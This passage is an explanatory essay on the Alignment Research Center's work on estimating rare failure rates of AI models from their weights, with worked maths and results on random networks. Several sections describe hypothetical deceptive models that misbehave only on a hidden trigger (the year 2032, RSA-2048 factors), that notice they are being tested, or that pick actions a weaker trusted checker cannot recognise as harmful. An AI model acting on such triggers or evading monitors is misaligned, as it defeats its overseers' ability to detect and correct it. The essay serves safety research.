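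A shift without reweighting has no such check. Training against activations that no input can produce may still be worthwhile as a safety margin, although it may use up some of the model's capacity on cases that never arise. The size of the smallest harmful shift is a less reliable guide to risk. One model might fail after a tiny shift that no prompt ever produces, while another fails only after a large shift that a common type of prompt produces. The second model would fail more often, even though it takes a larger shift to make it fail. To turn shift sizes into a failure rate, a tester would have to know how often real inputs produce each set of activations.

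## Estimating a failure probability from a model's internal structure

Most methods for measuring rare failures need the model, or an altered copy of it, to fail at least once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it would fail, without finding a failing input. Quadratic logit decomposition was an early attempt, but importance sampling beat it in Wu and Hilton's experiment. ARC is continuing this work because some failing inputs may be impossible to find.

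### The model that waits for 2032

In his 2025 talk, Hilton described a model that works out the current year from every input, for example from the dates on newspaper articles. The model does exactly what its developers want unless it concludes that the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different.

To see this failure, a tester needs an input that convinces the model that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on old articles might not be enough, because a capable model could notice that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president, and conclude that it is being tested. The tester also has no particular reason to try that year.

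Search can fail even if the tester knows what triggers the failure. The function SHA-256, for example, scrambles an input into a string of bits called a hash. Suppose a model fails only on inputs whose hash begins with 100 zeros. About 1 input in $2^{100}$, or $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, meets this condition, so a search that tried a billion inputs per second would take about 40 trillion years on average to find one. A gradient wouldn't help, because changing one character of the input scrambles the whole hash. But anyone who finds this condition inside the model can estimate the failure rate at $1/2^{100}$ by treating the bits as coin tosses.

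A failure that nobody can trigger today still matters, because someone might be able to trigger it later. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Testers can't write that prompt now, but anyone could if someone published the factors after the model's release.

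### A distribution wide enough to contain the trigger

Hilton suggests describing a distribution that contains convincing inputs instead of looking for one convincing input. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 can fill in the name at random, along with any other details that might reveal the test. Nearly all of the resulting documents will fail to convince the model. The distribution is still useful if a tiny fraction would convince it and the tester can calculate the probability of failure without drawing one of them.

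The calculation relies on structure inside the network. In Hilton's example, an algorithm finds three neurons that each check a different detail, and finds that the model would misbehave if all three became active at once. It doesn't need an input that activates all three. ARC gives numbers for a similar case, in which a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The failure rate is then

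$$(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}.$$

Naive sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one failure, but ARC estimates that about 3 million runs are enough to measure the three conditions separately. This estimate is optimistic, because a million runs would produce each condition only about once. Measuring each probability with a typical error of 10% would take about 100 million runs, which is still ten billion times fewer than naive sampling needs.

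A structural method might be able to estimate a failure probability from a description of the input distribution alone. It could then be used even for distributions that nobody can sample from, such as the inputs whose hash begins with 100 zeros.

ARC's more extreme illustration has 20 conditions. The failure criterion converts each action into a list of numbers and labels it a failure if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose the tester finds a feature in the model that pushes the action in each direction, and each feature is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the failure rate is

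$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

If all 20 features were always active together instead of independently, the failure rate would be 1 in 100, which is $10^{38}$ times higher. The accuracy of a structural estimate therefore depends on how accurately it captures which parts of the network depend on one another.

### Modelling one layer at a time

ARC's simplest general method follows the distribution of activations through the network. It assumes that the failure criterion is also a neural network, so that the model and the criterion together form one larger network with an output of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before:

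$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i), \qquad x_0 = x, \qquad x_n = C(M(x)).$$

If the input is random, the activations in every later layer are random too. Their exact distributions are too complicated to write down, so the method approximates each with a simpler distribution, $P_i$.

1. Start with $P_0$, the input distribution $D$.
2. Work out what the next layer would do to activations drawn from $P_i$, and choose the simple distribution $P_{i+1}$ that fits the result best.
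3. Repeat until the last layer. The probability that $P_n$ gives to an output of 1 is the estimated failure rate.

In the Gaussian version, every $P_i$ is a bell curve in many dimensions, described completely by its means $\mu$ and its covariances $\Sigma$, which record how each pair of activations varies together. When a layer multiplies its activations by a matrix of weights $W$, the result is another bell curve, with means $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^{\top}$, so this step is exact. But networks also contain nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is no longer a bell curve, so the method approximates it with the bell curve that has the same means and covariances.

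To see the error this substitution can introduce, suppose a single activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the ReLU. Afterwards its mean is about 0.40 and its standard deviation about 0.58. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation gives negative values a probability of about 25%, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The error is much worse for rare events. The true probability of a value above 4 is about 3 in 100,000, but the bell curve gives about 3.5 in 10 billion, which is roughly 90,000 times too low. Hilton reports a similar problem in the language-model experiments, where a bell curve that fit typical logits did not fit extreme ones well.

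ARC also proposed describing each layer as a sum of independent features, each with its own distribution of strengths. Choosing the features is difficult because one that signals lethal actions might be almost useless for describing the model's typical activations, so a program that optimizes overall fit could leave it out. One of the major open questions ARC lists is how to measure fit in a way that gives such features enough weight.

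Another problem with applying the Gaussian method to a language model is softmax, a function used in attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) derive exact means and covariances for several kinds of layer, but not for softmax, which they describe as an apparently open problem.

### A network that always outputs 1

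Better approximations within each layer wouldn't fix every error, because the method discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. ARC demonstrates this with a two-layer network. Let $h$ be a complicated function that gives 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern that the method can detect. The first layer passes on the input $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again from $x$ and outputs 1 if the two values match.

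The two values always match, so the network always outputs 1. But the method can't represent the relationship between $x$ and $h(x)$, so it treats the stored value as an independent coin toss. It therefore estimates the probability of a match at the second layer as one half.

A method that modelled both layers together could detect that they compute the same function, and treat $h(x)$ as one coin toss instead of two. But we would then have to decide whether the joint distribution may include combinations of activations that no input could produce. If it does, a network that checks its own calculations for consistency will seem to fail some checks that it would always pass in reality. If it doesn't, the estimate is the exact failure rate for some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if a failing input exists. This restriction rules out some sensible estimates, even though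 it sounds desirable.

### A probability for a mathematical fact

ARC's example is a randomly chosen function with $N$ possible inputs. The function is equally likely to be 0 on every input or to be 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. Telling which would take an impractical amount of computing.

If all inputs are equally probable, the true failure rate is 0 for the first kind of function and $1/N$ for the second. The reasonable estimate is the average of the two:

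$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

No function of either kind has this failure rate, so the estimate is certain to be wrong for whichever function the procedure chose. It is still reasonable because it equals the average failure rate over the functions that the procedure could have chosen.

The two fractions in the estimate measure different kinds of uncertainty. The $1/N$ is an ordinary failure rate that comes from the random choice of input, like the 5 in 100,000 for the million prompts. The $1/2$ is the tester's uncertainty about whether a failing input exists at all. The tester has the function's complete code, the list of inputs and their probabilities, which are enough to determine the answer, and is uncertain only because working it out would take too long.

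The $1/2$ is therefore a credence in a mathematical statement. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) compares such numbers to the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would accept, such as 50% that the trillionth digit of π is even. The gambler has all the information needed to determine the digit but hasn't done the computation. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

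A method that allows only possible activations can't produce the estimate $1/(2N)$. To give an estimate above zero, it would have to establish that a failing input exists, which is impractical by assumption, so its estimate would generally be zero. ARC suggests keeping only summary figures, such as averages and correlations, instead of a full distribution. There may be no distribution that matches all of these figures, but a method using them wouldn't need to detect that to give a useful estimate.

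### Why computational hardness may not be fatal

The most general objection is that accurate estimation is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give a fast way to solve many problems for which nobody knows one. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to find true-or-false values for a list of variables that satisfy every clause in a formula. A typical clause is "$x_1$ is true, or $x_3$ is false, or $x_4$ is true". A model could fail exactly when its input satisfies such a formula, so estimating its failure rate would mean estimating the share of inputs that satisfy the formula.

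ARC accepts the objection for the worst case but argues that structure still allows good guesses. Random values satisfy a clause with three different variables with a probability of 7/8. If the clauses were independent, they would satisfy a formula with $C$ clauses with a probability of

$$\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{C}.$$

For ARC's sample formula, with three clauses and five variables, this gives an estimate of 67%. In fact, 20 of the 32 possible combinations satisfy the formula, or 62.5%. Examining a formula more closely can correct larger errors. For example, if one variable helps satisfy 20 clauses when true and none when false, accounting for this typically raises the estimate about sevenfold.

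The simple calculation is correct on average for a formula with randomly chosen clauses, but it could be badly wrong for a formula that somebody chose because many inputs satisfy it. A trained model is more like the chosen formula, since training selects its weights for what they do. ARC replies that training is itself a practical calculation that found those weights, so the information needed for a better estimate must have been available during training, and a second process running alongside could record it.

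A model's finished weights might not be enough to estimate its failure probability. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless in general. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could avoid the problem, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for a realistic network.

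### The need for a reliable failure criterion

An accurate estimate is useful only if the criterion correctly identifies which actions are failures. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system inspect the stronger model's proposed actions. The checker would get more time, could question the stronger model about each part of a plan, could run its own experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand.

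Even if the checker recognised only one in a trillion harmful actions, a good enough structural method could still distinguish a model that sometimes attempts such actions from one that never does. The plan fails if the checker can never recognise some harmful actions and the stronger model can work out which ones. It also fails if the checker's false alarms are more frequent than a deceptive model's recognisable mistakes, because the deceptive model and the harmless one would then get similar estimates.

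ARC hopes to fix this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one the model chose because it would look harmless. This would require explaining why the model's actions normally pass the check and noticing when one passes for a different reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, however, an ARC researcher writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work, and that it is mostly on hold.

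### Triggers that the model can predict and the tester can't

During Hilton's talk, an audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger. Randomising details works only if the tester randomises the right ones.

ARC's suggestions include adding noise to ordinary inputs and estimating the failure rate over everything an automated red team could write. With enough noise, the inputs would approach a uniform distribution over all possible texts, which contains every trigger. But the failing inputs in that distribution may be mostly gibberish, and removing those failures might not make realistic ones much rarer.

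ARC acknowledges that these measures won't catch every deceptive model. A model's trigger might be a future event that it can predict from evidence its testers don't understand, or the answer to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve. ARC eventually hopes to give the estimator all the relevant knowledge that the model gains in training. The estimator could then assign some probability to any trigger that this knowledge gives reason to expect. This again depends on recording what training adds to the network, so solving that problem would help with both hardness and unknown triggers.

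### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the more specific goal of doing at least as well as random sampling. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" method can estimate it at least as accurately with about as much computation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main requirement is that a method never assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a function of $n$ bits is nearly always 0, but the function gives 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate its average at 1. A mechanistic method with no further explanation would give $100/2^n$, which counts only the tested inputs. It could give 1 only after finding out why the function is 1 on every input.

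The method can receive an explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't have to be able to understand it. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is the random input and $c$ is a context that sets the question. Sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs has an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The principle says that for every network there is an explanation with which an estimator $G$ can, in about the same time, achieve

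$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The context prevents a trick. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply state the answer.

ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that surprising results have causes. Suppose that a simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.50 for a circuit with 100 input bits, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Different parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, and an explanation can include this fact. Or only ten of the bits might affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes fewer runs than sampling.

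Matching sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If the failure rate $p$ is far below $\varepsilon^2$, the variance is about $p$ and sampling has an expected squared error of about $\varepsilon^2 p$. An estimate of zero, meaning that the model never fails, has a smaller squared error of $p^2$, so it would meet the required accuracy. ARC expects a mechanistic method that matches sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones. The safety application depends on this expectation, which is not part of the principle.

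### Results for random networks

The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve.

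Their method extends the Gaussian one by tracking higher-order cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve, along with the means and covariances from layer to layer. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation. For a network with a fixed number of layers, each $n$ units wide, Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given high accuracy with about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

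In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that they would again do better than sampling in wider networks.

Wu and colleagues also estimated low probabilities directly. They defined the rare event as a value above 3 in the last hidden layer, and gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 naive samples require. For events with a probability near 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss entirely, the method's typical error was under 30%. It was more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. This is the clearest evidence so far that a calculation from the weights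 can measure events too rare for sampling. However, these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current programs spend most of their running time on steps that add little to that count, so the saving in time may be smaller.

Random networks are the easiest case because training has not added any structure to them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the network stopped being random. They propose treating a partly trained network as a structured component plus a random one, and leave the details to future work.

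### ARC's agenda in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View* describes the full plan. A program would monitor a model's training, convert new structure in the model into advice for an estimator, and use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe over a realistic input distribution. The developer would then train the model to lower that probability. If producing the explanation took as much compute as training, the total compute would roughly double, an increase ARC considers small.

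The step from structure to advice is the least developed. An ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but had not solved that case.

Developers also can't learn from a network's weights how often people will ask for homework help. ARC would therefore allow sampling to learn about users' inputs, but still forbid it for learning about the model. It treats the two differently because training has heavily selected the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas users' questions haven't been selected in that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

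The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also offering outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for methods that improve estimates on random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that current methods break down as networks get deeper, and that the ultimate goal is to make estimates for trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that there is an explanation that would make this prediction possible. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations will be nearly as easy as training the models, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems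 make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
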